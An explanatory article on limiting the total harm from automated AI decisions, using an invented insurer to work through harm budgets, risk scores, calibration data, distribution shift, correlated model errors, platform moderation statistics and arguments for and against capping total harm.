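# Limiting the total harm from large numbers of automated AI decisions

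## Automated decisions, risk scores and calibration data

An automated decision system is a computer program that decides individual cases, such as insurance claims or loan applications, with little or no human involvement. People usually judge such a system by its error rate, the fraction of its decisions that are wrong, but this doesn't reflect how many decisions it makes. A program that wrongs one person in every hundred cases wrongs 10,000 people if it decides a million cases.

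To limit total harm, the deployer (the organisation that uses the program) first sets how many harmful mistakes it will permit in a year, then works out how many cases, and which ones, the program may decide. Statisticians and computer scientists have developed several methods for this. Their guarantees differ, but they use much the same components: a program that proposes decisions, a score that ranks cases by risk, people to decide the cases that the program should not, and a set of past cases with known correct answers.

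Health insurers and plan administrators review millions of claims a year with some form of automation, often with no human involved in the decision, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the American health-policy research organisation KFF. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reported on 93 US health insurers. For individual policies, 52 companies listed approving treatment requests among their actual or intended uses of AI, and 9 listed denying them. Some companies also mentioned using AI to route claims to manual examiners.

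### An invented insurer

The running example uses a fictional insurer and invented numbers. The insurer receives 1,000,000 claims a year. If its AI decided every claim alone, it would wrongly deny 1%, or 10,000. The insurer will permit at most 500 wrongful denials a year. To help it stay within that limit, it has 20,000 past claims with known correct answers.

A *harmful error* is a wrong decision that injures someone, which here means denying a valid claim. Paying an invalid claim is also a mistake, but it is not counted because the insurer bears the cost and the claimant loses nothing. The figure of 500 is the insurer's *harm budget*, the maximum number of harmful errors, or their maximum total severity, that a deployer permits in a stated period.

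A real insurer could not let an AI issue every kind of denial. In Illinois, for instance, only a clinician may deny a claim as not medically necessary. Four states passed bills in 2025 against using AI to deny such claims or requests for prior approval, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). KFF notes, however, that such laws do not necessarily cover administrative denials, such as a finding that the plan excludes the treatment. The invented insurer's claims are easiest to picture as ones decided on administrative grounds.

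### From a claim to a decision

The file for each claim contains the treatment, the billing codes, the terms of the policy and the patient's earlier claims. The AI reads the file and proposes to pay or deny the claim. Before the proposal takes effect, the system computes a *risk score*, a number that reflects how likely the proposal is to be a harmful error. A low score means a harmful error seems unlikely.

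The insurer has set a *threshold* in advance. If the score is at or below the threshold, the AI's proposal becomes the decision without human review. If the score is above it, a person decides the claim. The fraction of claims that the AI decides alone is the *automated share*. Researchers call this fraction coverage, a word that has a different meaning in insurance. Raising the threshold increases the automated share and saves staff time, but the added claims have higher scores than those already automated.

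One way to get risk scores is to train a second model to predict the harm that each decision would do, as *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) suggests. Another is to ask the AI system the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, as *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) does. If eight runs out of ten end in "deny", the insurer could use the share that disagree, 0.2, as the risk score. This method doesn't require access to the AI's internals, which an insurer that rents its model from a vendor may not have.

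However, repeated runs can agree on a wrong answer. Mouzouni shows that when the most frequent answer is wrong, further runs only make it look more certain. An AI that misunderstands one clause of the policy may do so in all ten runs, and the resulting denial will have a very low risk score. The scores are therefore best treated as a ranking of the claims, possibly a poor one, and not as true probabilities of error unless someone has checked them against past claims.

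To add up harm, the insurer must give each decision a *loss*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures the harm done by that decision. In the simplest version, a wrongful denial has a loss of 1 and everything else has a loss of 0, so the sum over the year is the number of wrongful denials. The insurer could also grade the losses, giving 0.02 to wrongly refusing a routine blood test and 1 to wrongly refusing a cancer drug. Bai and Jin give graded examples from medicine, including how far an AI-written radiology report differs in meaning from an expert's report on the same image. They write the harm from one case as L × ψ, where L is the loss that the AI's decision would cause and ψ is 1 if the AI decides alone and 0 otherwise.

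Setting ψ to 0 means counting no harm from a claim once it goes to a person, which is only right if the person decides correctly. The invented insurer's reviewers always do, but real reviewers get tired and disagree with one another. A separate line of research, on "learning to defer", treats the human as a second decision-maker with their own error rate. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes that in that research the choice of who decides depends on how the model's error compares with the expert's, not only on the model's confidence. A deployer whose reviewers make mistakes would have to add the harm from those mistakes to the total, or accept that its budget covers only the AI's mistakes.

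### Past claims with known answers

The correct answer to a case is its *label*. For a claim, the label is "valid" or "invalid". Nobody knows a new claim's label when it comes in, so the insurer must choose which decisions to trust before it can see which are wrong.

The insurer can, however, test its AI on old claims. The *calibration set* consists of past cases with known labels, which the deployer keeps out of training and uses to set the threshold. The insurer runs its AI on the 20,000 calibration claims, records each proposal and risk score, and compares the proposals with the labels. At an error rate of 1%, it should find about 200 wrongful denials, and it can see what scores they had. The calibration claims are kept out of training because an AI tends to do better on claims it has already learned from, so its errors on those claims would understate its future errors. *Theoretical Foundations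 of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026), a textbook on attaching error bounds to predictions, starts with a procedure that uses half of the data to fit the model and the other half to calibrate it.

Labels are expensive because somebody competent has to reopen each file. They can also be wrong, a problem that *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) examines for methods that select cases using calibration data. Because harmful errors are rare, a few wrong labels can greatly distort an estimate of the harm. The invented insurer's labels contain no such mistakes, but suppose its reviewers had labelled 100 of the 20,000 claims as valid when the AI was right to deny them. The insurer would then count 300 wrongful denials instead of 200, so errors in 0.5% of the labels would inflate its estimate of the harm by 50%.

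### Exchangeability

Calibrating on old claims is only useful if the new ones resemble them. Stated precisely, this assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that swapping calibration cases with new cases would not change their joint probabilities.

Angelopoulos and colleagues informally describe an exchangeable sequence as "equally likely to appear in any order". If the 20,000 calibration claims and a new claim are exchangeable, and somebody removes the dates and shuffles them, the new claim is equally likely to be in any of the 20,001 positions and its contents don't help identify it. Claims are exchangeable if each comes independently from the same unchanging source, or if somebody draws the calibration claims and the new claims at random from one large collection.

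Exchangeable claims need not be independent. The textbook gives an example with two quantities that can each be 0 or 1. The pairs (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 3/8, and the pairs (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/8. The quantities are exchangeable because swapping them changes none of the probabilities. But they are dependent, because if the first is 0, the second is probably 1.

Quite ordinary events break the assumption. Mouzouni lists three:

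- Someone picks the calibration cases by hand, for example because they are difficult. An insurer that calibrates on its archive of disputed claims has done this.
- Someone updates the AI after calibration. The old scores then describe a program that is no longer in use.
- Someone chooses new cases with knowledge of the calibration set, in order to defeat the system. A fraudulent billing firm has every reason to try.

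A change of season alone can make calibration data unrepresentative. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) gives the example of calibrating on January to November and then predicting December, when the data follow a different pattern. It also describes a forecast that starts just after a sudden heat spike, when the next day is likely to be hot too and a model calibrated on mild days will be far off. Unusual claims can cluster in the same way, since one faulty update to a hospital's billing software might produce a thousand of them in a week.

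The deployed system can change the cases it receives. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a program that predicts congestion on a network link. If engineers reroute traffic in response, the prediction stops being true. Similarly, clinics that notice which billing codes are approved quickly will use those codes more often, so the AI will have caused next year's files to differ from the calibration set.

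Automation also affects which labels the insurer sees. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study lenders, who learn whether accepted applicants repay but never learn what rejected applicants would have done. In a deliberately extreme example, they suppose that every applicant would repay but the lender accepts only one in ten, all of one type. Retraining on only the accepted applicants pushes the model to one end of its permitted range, while data on all the applicants would have kept it at the other. Similarly, if an insurer reopens a denied claim only when the claimant appeals, its labelled denials come from people with the time and knowledge to appeal, and wrongful denials that nobody contests never enter the calibration set.

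### Three kinds of distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the cases used for calibration and the cases met in use. Researchers classify shifts by what changes and what stays the same, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes the usual three kinds. In the insurer's case, the two things that can change or stay the same are the contents of the file and the label, valid or invalid.

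In *covariate shift*, the mix of files changes, but a file with given contents is as likely to be valid as before. Suppose hip operations make up 10% of claims, and the AI wrongly denies 5.5% of them but only 0.5% of everything else. Its overall error rate is then 1%. Now the insurer takes over a plan for retired people, and hip operations rise to 20% of its claims. The AI is no worse at any type of claim, but its overall error rate rises to 1.5%. On a million claims, that means 15,000 wrongful denials instead of 10,000.

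In *prevalence shift*, the proportion of valid claims changes, but the typical features of valid claims stay the same, and so do those of invalid claims. Suppose 100 past claims lacked a referral letter, and 10 of those were valid. A campaign against fraud then discourages half of all invalid claims, equally across every type. There are now 45 invalid claims without a letter for every 10 valid ones, so the chance that such a claim is valid has risen from 10% to about 18%. A risk score that treats the missing letter as it did last year will make these denials look safer than they are. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* calls this prior probability shift and lists seven other names for it, including label shift, the term that Angelopoulos and colleagues use.

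In *concept shift*, the connection between file and label changes. Suppose that from January the insurer's policy covers physiotherapy without a referral. A claim that was invalid in December is now valid, even though the file is the same, and an AI trained on the old rule keeps denying it. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in loan policy as a common example in lending. Concept shift makes some of the old labels incorrect, so somebody has to reopen the files. When only the mix of claims or the proportion of valid ones changes, the old labels are still right, and the insurer may be able to give those files different weights instead.

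Real shifts in data rarely happen one at a time, and some insurers do not check for them. In the survey Humphreys summarised, 63 companies said they test for model drift, the gradual loss of fit between a model and its data, and 25 said they do not.

Suppose for now that the coming year's million claims are exchangeable with the 20,000 on file. The AI would wrongly deny 10,000 claims if it decided them all, and the insurer's limit is 500. If the insurer picked claims for automation at random, it could automate only one in twenty. The AI would then decide 50,000 claims, with about 500 wrongful denials on average, and staff would have to decide the other 950,000. The insurer can automate more only if the AI's errors are concentrated in claims that the insurer can identify beforehand and send to a person.

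## Error rates, expected totals and actual totals

The insurer that automates one claim in twenty at random will wrongly deny 500 claims a year on average. The actual number will vary from year to year, and the insurer can't tell from the average by how much. Those 500 errors are 0.05% of all claims received, 1% of the claims the AI decides and, if the AI denies one claim in ten, 10% of its denials. The insurer could conclude that the system is safe or unsafe depending on which figure it looks at.

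### Five quantities

Suppose m cases arrive in a year. The *realised total*, T, is the sum of the harm that the AI does in each case, L × ψ. In the table, E[ ] is an average over imagined repetitions of calibration and deployment, and P( ) is a probability. The last column assumes that the AI decides 50,000 random claims, denies 5,000 of them and is wrong about 500.

| Quantity | Definition | Value for the insurer |
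|---|---|---|
| Error rate per decision | E[L × ψ], with a loss of 1 for each harmful error | 0.0005 |
| Expected total | E[T] | 500 |
| Probability of exceeding k | P(T > k) | about 0.49 for k = 500, if errors are independent |
| Fraction of wrong actions | wrong actions divided by actions taken, or 0 if there are none | 0.10 |
| Severity-weighted total | T, with losses graded from 0 to 1 | 10 if each denial concerned a routine blood test (loss 0.02), 500 if each concerned a cancer drug (loss 1) |

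Bai and Jin call E[L × ψ] the marginal deployment risk and E[T] the total deployment risk. In multiple testing, the branch of statistics that deals with many hypothesis tests at once, the expected number of false alarms is called the per-family error rate, and the probability of at least one false alarm is called the family-wise error rate. The false discovery rate, discussed below, is the average fraction of actions that are wrong.

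The error rate in the table counts every claim in its denominator, including those that staff decide, so it is much lower than the error rate among the AI's own decisions. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) tested a language model that withholds its answer to a mathematics problem when it is too uncertain. On one set of problems, the model submitted answers to 41.0% and got 7.1% of all the problems wrong, so a user who saw only the submitted answers would see an error rate of about 17%.

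An AI with a low error rate can still take a large number of wrong actions. If the insurer's AI issued 100,000 denials and only 2% were wrong, it would injure 2,000 people, four times the budget. An AI that issued five denials and got four wrong would have an 80% error rate but injure only four people. Bai and Jin recommend limiting the average over all cases when there is a fixed risk budget, since this permits a few relatively risky decisions. They recommend limiting the average over automated cases when the deployer wants to automate only low-risk cases.

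The probability of exceeding 500 can also be low when the expected total is high. Suppose that in 199 years out of 200 the AI makes no harmful errors, but in the remaining year someone enters a wrong exclusion into its policy table, causing it to wrongly deny 200,000 claims. The probability of exceeding 500 is 0.5%, but the expected total is 1,000.

Weighting by severity can make harm to a large number of people look acceptable. If an insurer wrongly refuses 20,000 blood tests and counts each refusal as a loss of 0.02, the total is 400, which is within a severity budget of 500. Whether that total is tolerable depends on the 0.02, which was chosen by the insurer rather than the patients.

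A plain count can fail in the opposite way, because one failure may do enormous damage. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, discuss Knight Capital, an American trading firm that installed faulty software in 2012 and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. They calculate the expected loss per decision by multiplying the probability of a failure, the probability that a failure leads to harm at the given level of automation, and the average severity of the harm. The insurer's AI proposes a wrongful denial in 1% of claims, and 5% of those proposals take effect without review. If the average severity is 0.2, the expected loss per claim is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0001, or 100 over the year.

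The inference that Knight Capital's software installation had a 98% chance of failing is mistaken because it treats an actual loss as an expected one. It comes from setting the $440 million loss equal to the formula's result. But an installation with a 1% chance of failing could have produced exactly the same loss, so the expected loss can't be worked out from this one actual loss.

### From a budget to a permitted average loss

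A deployer can divide a harm budget B by the number of cases, m, to get a limit on the average loss per case. For the insurer, B/m is 500/1,000,000, or 0.0005. Conversely, Bai and Jin state that if the average loss per case is at most α, the expected total over m cases is at most αm. Expected losses add up whether or not the errors are independent, so this conversion requires no assumption about what causes the errors. It also works for graded losses.

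The 0.0005 is an average over all claims, so the error rate the insurer can tolerate among automated claims depends on what share it automates. If the AI decides 5% of claims, up to 1% of its decisions can be wrong, but if it decides 50%, the limit falls to 0.1%.

At a fixed rate, the expected total grows with volume. If the insurer keeps the average loss at 0.0005 while growing to 3,000,000 claims a year, its expected total rises to 1,500. To keep the total at 500, it must reduce the average loss to about 0.00017. The next section discusses whether a growing company should have to meet an ever stricter standard.

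In January, the insurer doesn't know how many claims will arrive by December. It could divide the budget by a number of claims it is confident won't be exceeded, say 1,250,000. The permitted average loss then falls to 0.0004. If only 1,000,000 claims arrive, the expected total is at most 400, and staff will have decided some claims that the AI could have decided within the budget.

Alternatively, the insurer could keep the limit at 0.0005 and stop automating after the millionth claim. No decision has a negative loss, so stopping can't raise the total. The expected total stays at or below 500 however many claims arrive, as long as they remain exchangeable with the calibration claims. But staff must then decide every claim after the millionth, possibly during the busiest weeks of the year.

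Dividing the budget by a forecast of the average volume is riskier, because the average loss per claim may be higher in busy years. Suppose half of all years have 500,000 claims and an average loss of 0.0002 per claim. The other half have an epidemic, with 1,500,000 claims, many of them unfamiliar to the AI, and an average loss of 0.0006 per claim. Multiplying the average volume of 1,000,000 by the average of the two yearly rates, 0.0004, gives a total of 400. But the expected total is 500, because the two kinds of year have expected totals of 100 and 900 and are equally common.

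Total harm is hard to interpret without knowing how many decisions produced it. An insurer with 500 wrongful denials among 50,000 automated claims has a much higher error rate than one with 500 among 900,000, though both have harmed the same number of people. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that if reported AI harms double, the systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, or use may have doubled. It also isn't obvious what to divide by. In a hospital, Santoro suggests, the denominator could be every output of the model, every clinical decision it assists or every patient encounter in which it is active, and each gives a different rate for the same harms.

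### Platform reports under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report on how they moderate content. According to the European Commission, the reports should include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. For the largest platforms, these figures allow a rough estimate of the total number of errors.

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) states that automated systems removed 19,339,681 items of ordinary user content, such as posts and comments, in the EU from January to June 2025. As an indicator of error, Meta gives the percentage of automated actions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. Applying that rate to the Facebook removals alone gives about 790,000 reversals.

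The real number was probably higher. For ordinary content on Facebook, Meta's reversal rates ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, all above the combined figure. Even a 5.9% rate would mean 1.1 million reversals. But reversals are only a rough guide to errors because, as Meta cautions, some restored content was not removed by mistake and some mistaken removals are never restored.

Meta's automated systems also closed 105,392,573 Facebook accounts in the same period. Meta reinstated 861,537 accounts after complaints, equal to less than 1% of all the accounts it closed, whether automatically or not.

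Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.0000 for the second half of 2025, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). Accuracy normally counts all correct decisions, including decisions to leave harmless posts alone, and most posts are harmless. Facebook also reported a precision of 0.96, meaning that 4% of the items its automated systems flagged did not break the rules, and 171.81 million moderation actions taken on its own initiative to enforce its terms. If 4% of those actions were wrong, Facebook made about 6.9 million harmful errors in half a year, even though its accuracy rounds to 100%. The estimate is rough because the precision figure covers only automated systems, while the action count may include decisions by people.

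Meta's worldwide figures show the same contrast. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram, and that those mistakes made up about one removal in ten. Users produced hundreds of billions of items that quarter, so a rate just under 0.1% could mean hundreds of millions of wrongful removals. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) states that about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct by the end of the first half of 2026.

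TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, the trade publication Social Media Today reported. TikTok said that automation dealt with 93.8% of violating content and that 97.6% of automated decisions were correct. If 93.8% is also the automated share of removals, TikTok's systems removed about 105 million items, about 2.5 million of them wrongly.

Even the number of decisions is uncertain. Trujillo and colleagues compared the platforms' reports with the EU's database of individual moderation decisions. The totals should match, but TikTok reported 258.69 million actions on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, while the database contained 169.18 million. At an error rate of 2.4%, the difference of 89.51 million actions would include about 2.1 million errors.

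Since the DSA took effect, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own complaint systems, according to the European Commission. That is almost 50 million reversals. People who believe they were wronged are more likely to appeal, so the 30% is not an error rate for moderation as a whole.

### How far the realised total can be from the expected total

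If a deployer brings the expected number of injuries down to exactly 500, the actual number can still be higher. In Chen and Li's experiment, a method set to give wrong answers to at most 6.5% of problems on average gave wrong answers to 7.1%. This doesn't contradict their guarantee, which concerns the average over many repetitions. Part of such a gap can come from the calibration sample, as the section on conformal risk control explains, but the actual total would vary even if the insurer knew its AI's average error rate exactly.

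If harmful errors occur independently, the total varies little from year to year. The probability p that a claim ends in a harmful error is 0.0005 here, so the variance of the total is m × p × (1 − p), or 499.75, and the standard deviation, its square root, is about 22. The total will lie between roughly 455 and 545 in about 95% of years, but it will exceed 500 in almost half of all years. To reduce that chance to 5%, the insurer would have to lower its expected total to about 465, a modest reduction of 7%.

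The number of errors varies far more when they have shared causes. A standard way to describe such errors is the *beta-binomial model*, in which each year has its own error rate, θ, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p. Beta distributions are a family of probability distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1. Errors within a year are independent given that year's θ, but they are correlated overall because they share it.

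To derive the variance, let X be 1 for a claim that ends in a harmful error and 0 otherwise:

- Each X has variance p(1 − p), and there are m of them.
- Any two have a covariance equal to the variance of θ. If their correlation is ρ, this covariance is ρp(1 − p). There are m(m − 1) ordered pairs.
- The variance of the total is the sum of these parts: mp(1 − p) + m(m − 1)ρp(1 − p), which equals mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

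With ρ = 0.001, the factor in square brackets is about 1,001. The variance rises from 499.75 to about 500,250 and the standard deviation from 22 to about 707, although the expected total is still 500.

Even a correlation of 0.001 is substantial for such rare events. If one claim ends in a harmful error, the probability that any other particular claim does too is p + ρ(1 − p), or about 0.0015, which is three times the usual probability.

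In this example the beta distribution has parameters of about 0.5 and 998.5, and the distribution of the yearly total is very lopsided. Half of all years have fewer than about 230 wrongful denials, but roughly one year in three has more than 500, and one in twenty has more than 1,900. An insurer that had seen only a few ordinary years would think its AI much safer than it is. It might not discover the mistake from its calibration set, because 20,000 claims from one year can be used to estimate that year's error rate but not how much the rate varies between years. If the totals in good and bad years all fell by the same proportion, the insurer would have to reduce its expected total to about 130 to have a 95% chance of staying within 500.

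The standard deviation of 707 applies when a shared cause can affect all million claims. If the same correlation existed only within separate groups of 1,000 claims, such as those from one hospital, it would be about 32. So a deployer needs to ask how many decisions a single fault could affect, as well as how likely a fault is.

If the insurer doesn't know how errors are related, it can rely only on *Markov's inequality*. Under this inequality, the probability that a non-negative total reaches t is at most the expected total divided by t. With an expected total of 500, the probability of 5,000 or more wrongful denials could be as high as 10%. For example, an AI that wrongly denied 5,000 claims in one year out of ten, and none in the other nine, would have this expected total.

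### Errors with shared causes

Real moderation systems make errors in bursts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. The increase lasted for a very brief part of the quarter, and Meta reported that its rate of mistakes otherwise remained consistent. A similar bug that nobody noticed for months would have added far more to the total.

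If the insurer's AI runs on a language model, the insurer could have a second model check each denial for such faults, but this works well only if the two models make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some questions may have leaked into the models' training data, but the average was 0.78 on the 414 questions that showed no signs of this.

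Suppose the insurer has two models that each wrongly deny 1% of claims, and it denies a claim only if both would deny it. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 100 of the million claims. With a correlation of 0.77, both would be wrong on about 7,700, so the second model would prevent fewer than a quarter of the 10,000 wrongful denials that one model would make alone. Wrongful denials differ from forecasting errors, so the insurer would have to measure the correlation on its own claims.

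Similar results come from multiple-choice tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. Each of these questions had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among those options at random, about 23% would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, depending on the question. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, because models that gave the same correct answer would be marked wrong.

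Those models are now old, but better models may not make more independent mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used three datasets, covering 349, 71 and 20 models, and measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often. Two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, agreed on 97% of the questions that both missed. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, agreed on 99.87%, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A deployer therefore can't assume that models from different vendors make independent mistakes.

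These studies compare different models on the same questions, whereas the spread of the insurer's total depends on how one model's errors on different claims are related. Their findings matter most when many organisations depend on the same model or on closely related ones. If twenty insurers each expect 500 wrongful denials a year, with a standard deviation of 707, their combined expected total is 10,000. If their totals vary independently, the standard deviation of the combined total is about 3,200. If they all rent one model and its faults affect them all equally, it is about 14,100. Each insurer's own figures are the same in both cases, so none of them could detect the difference from its own records.

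## Arguments for and against a cap on total harm

A deployer could object to any limit on its total. If the insurer's AI makes few mistakes for the number of claims it handles, the insurer could say that it treats its claimants well and that a large total only shows how many customers it has. The argument for a cap has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Harms to different people add up.
2. The deployer can foresee roughly how many people it will harm, though not which people.
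3. The deployer chooses how many cases to automate.
4. The deployer should therefore answer for the total.

### Adding up harms to different people

When the harms are alike, it is hard to deny that 10,000 wrongful denials are worse than 500. Adding is more controversial when some harms are much smaller than others. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *Quantifying Harm*, discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, who argues that three common judgements contradict one another:

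- One premature death is worse than five million moderate headaches.
- Five million headaches are worse than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, since people accept about that risk when they drive out to buy headache medication.
- Five million people each running that risk, for instance from a poisonous gas, is worse than one death, since about five of them will die.

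Beckers and colleagues reply that people treat the familiar risk of driving as practically zero and exaggerate an unfamiliar one such as gas, so they are judging two different perceived risks. This explains why people judge the cases differently, but about five people die in both. One driver can sensibly ignore a one-in-a-million risk, but an organisation that imposes it on five million people should expect those deaths.

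A cap on total harm still requires weights for unequal harms. With the losses used earlier, 50 wrongly refused blood tests count as much as one wrongly refused cancer drug. An insurer that rejects this trade-off can set separate budgets, such as 20 wrongful refusals of urgent treatment and 480 of anything else. It could not wrongly refuse a twenty-first urgent treatment, however few blood tests it wrongly refused. But staff may have to review more claims, because the insurer can't move unused allowance from one budget to the other.

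### Foresight and the choice of volume

An insurer can't name the people its AI will wrong, but it can estimate their number from past claims. The same fault could affect many decisions and push the actual total far above the estimate. The insurer also knows this in advance, so the uncertainty is a reason for it to automate less.

Beckers and colleagues consider a measure of harm that discounts small probabilities, as people often do. In their example, a manufacturer can set its driverless cars to drive at the speed limit, with a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash on each trip, or at 80% of the limit, with half the risk. Buyers prefer the faster cars even when they know these figures, and the measure matches their preference if it treats such small probabilities as zero. But over a billion trips the faster cars would kill about 1,000 people and the slower ones about 500, so a measure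 that counts none of these deaths can't be the basis of a harm budget.

The number of decisions depends heavily on policy. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) compares two parts of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. In 2023, the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans made nearly 50 million decisions on requests for prior approval, almost two per member. Traditional Medicare, which requires prior approval for only a few services, made fewer than 400,000, or about one per hundred members. The private insurers chose to require prior approval far more often, and each decision could wrongly refuse treatment, though AI did not make all of them.

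Whether a growing insurer should meet a stricter standard depends on where its new cases come from. In the earlier example, the insurer grows to 3,000,000 claims at a constant error rate of 0.05%, so its expected wrongful denials rise from 500 to 1,500. If the extra claims come from rivals that wrongly denied 0.1% of them, the growth prevents 1,000 wrongful denials, and a fixed budget of 500 would discourage it. If the insurer used to pay the extra claims without review, the growth causes 1,000 wrongful denials. It seems reasonable for a budget to grow with cases taken over from elsewhere, but not with decisions that the deployer has newly created.

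Even if all three premises hold, the insurer may not need a cap. It could answer for the total harm by compensating everyone it wrongs, and the expense would discourage it from automating too much. But this works only if the victims come forward. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Over 300,000 denials were reversed, but nobody challenged about 2.8 million others. The error rate among those was probably lower, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If it was even 10%, about 280,000 people received neither treatment nor compensation. The case for a cap is strongest where most victims stay silent, provided that the deployer looks for mistakes itself instead of waiting for complaints.

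### When people make more mistakes than the AI

A cap on the AI's errors can increase the total number of errors. Suppose the insurer's reviewers, whom we have so far assumed to be always correct, wrongly deny 3% of claims, three times the AI's rate. If the AI decided every claim, there would be 10,000 wrongful denials. If the insurer instead picks claims to automate at random, it must send 950,000 to reviewers to keep the AI within its budget of 500 wrongful denials, and the reviewers will wrongly deny 28,500 of them. The insurer meets its budget by cutting the AI's errors by 95%, but total wrongful denials nearly triple to 29,000.

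Good risk scores reduce the problem by letting the insurer automate more claims within the same budget. The table shows the total for three different shares of automated claims. In each case, the AI makes 500 errors on the claims it keeps and would have made 9,500 on the claims it passes on.

| Automated share | Claims sent to reviewers | Total if reviewers wrongly deny 3% | Total if reviewers wrongly deny 0.5% | Reviewers' error rate above which the cap does harm |
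|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950,000 | 29,000 | 5,250 | 1.0% |
| 60% | 400,000 | 12,500 | 2,500 | 2.4% |
| 90% | 100,000 | 3,500 | 1,000 | 9.5% |

The last column is the AI's error rate on the claims sent to reviewers, calculated as 9,500 divided by the number of those claims. The cap reduces harm only if reviewers do better than the AI on these claims. Their average error rate over all claims doesn't show whether they do, because the claims with high risk scores may be hard for people too.

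The insurer can find out by having reviewers decide the calibration claims without seeing the known answers. Few deployers have such a comparison. Santoro notes that even a well-measured rate of bad outcomes in AI-assisted medical care can't show that the AI caused them, because showing that would require a controlled comparison with unassisted care.

One argument for capping the AI alone is that a single fault can affect all its decisions, while hundreds of human reviewers are unlikely all to make the same mistake at once. This justifies accepting some extra harm to protect against a disastrous year, but it does not seem to justify 19,000 extra wrongful denials in an ordinary one.

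A better reply is that the budget should cover all the insurer's decisions, whether made by a person or an AI, because a claimant whose valid claim is refused loses the same amount in both cases. The insurer would then send each claim to whichever decision-maker is less likely to get it wrong. But with reviewers who err 3% of the time, none of the totals in the table comes near 500. The insurer would need better reviewers or second opinions, or it would have to pay doubtful claims without further review. Paying them causes no harmful errors, but it costs money, which the insurer may recover by raising premiums.

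### Comparing the AI with the old process

Another reply is to count only harm beyond what the old process caused. If reviewers used to decide every claim and wrongly denied 30,000 a year, an AI that wrongly denies 10,000 has reduced harm by 20,000 wrongful denials a year. But if the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers' mistakes, only about 300 claimants would be wrongly denied by both. Around 29,700 people are better off with the AI, and around 9,700 are wrongly denied by it when a reviewer would have paid them. The change is a large improvement overall, but those 9,700 can still complain that the AI harmed them.

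The definition of harm in *Quantifying Harm* would count all 10,000. Beckers and colleagues measure a person's harm as max(0, min(d, u′) − u), where u is the value to the person of what happened, u′ is the value of what would have happened under an alternative action, and d is a default, the value the person could reasonably expect. If several alternatives were possible, the measure uses the one that gives the largest harm. For a valid claim, if payment is worth 1, denial is worth 0 and the default is 1, then u′ is 1 because the insurer could have paid. The harm of denying the claim is therefore 1, even if a human reviewer would have denied it too.

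The choice of default can reverse which option counts as more harmful. In one of their examples, medication keeps a patient stable at a value of 0.5. Surgery cures the patient, for a value of 1, but carries a risk of death, which has a value of 0. If the risk of death is 10% and the default is full health, the medication does harm of 0.5 and the surgery does expected harm of 0.1. If the default is instead the patient's present condition, the medication does no harm and the surgery does expected harm of 0.05.

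Comparing an AI with the process it replaced can help an insurer decide whether to automate, but it is a poor way to set how much harm to permit. The worse the insurer's reviewers used to be, the more wrongful denials it can cause while still claiming an improvement. And if it used to pay some claims without review, every wrongful denial of those claims is new.

### Evasion and delay

An insurer with a budget of 500 could split itself into 20 companies, each with its own budget of 500, and wrongly deny 10,000 claims in total. A regulator can prevent this by counting companies under common control together. California's law on advanced AI, discussed below, does so when it measures a developer's revenue. But that rule wouldn't cover 20 unrelated insurers that rent the same model. A regulator could instead set one budget for the whole market and divide it according to the number of claims each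 insurer handles. A budget for the model's vendor would also cover all 20, but the vendor may never learn which denials were wrong.

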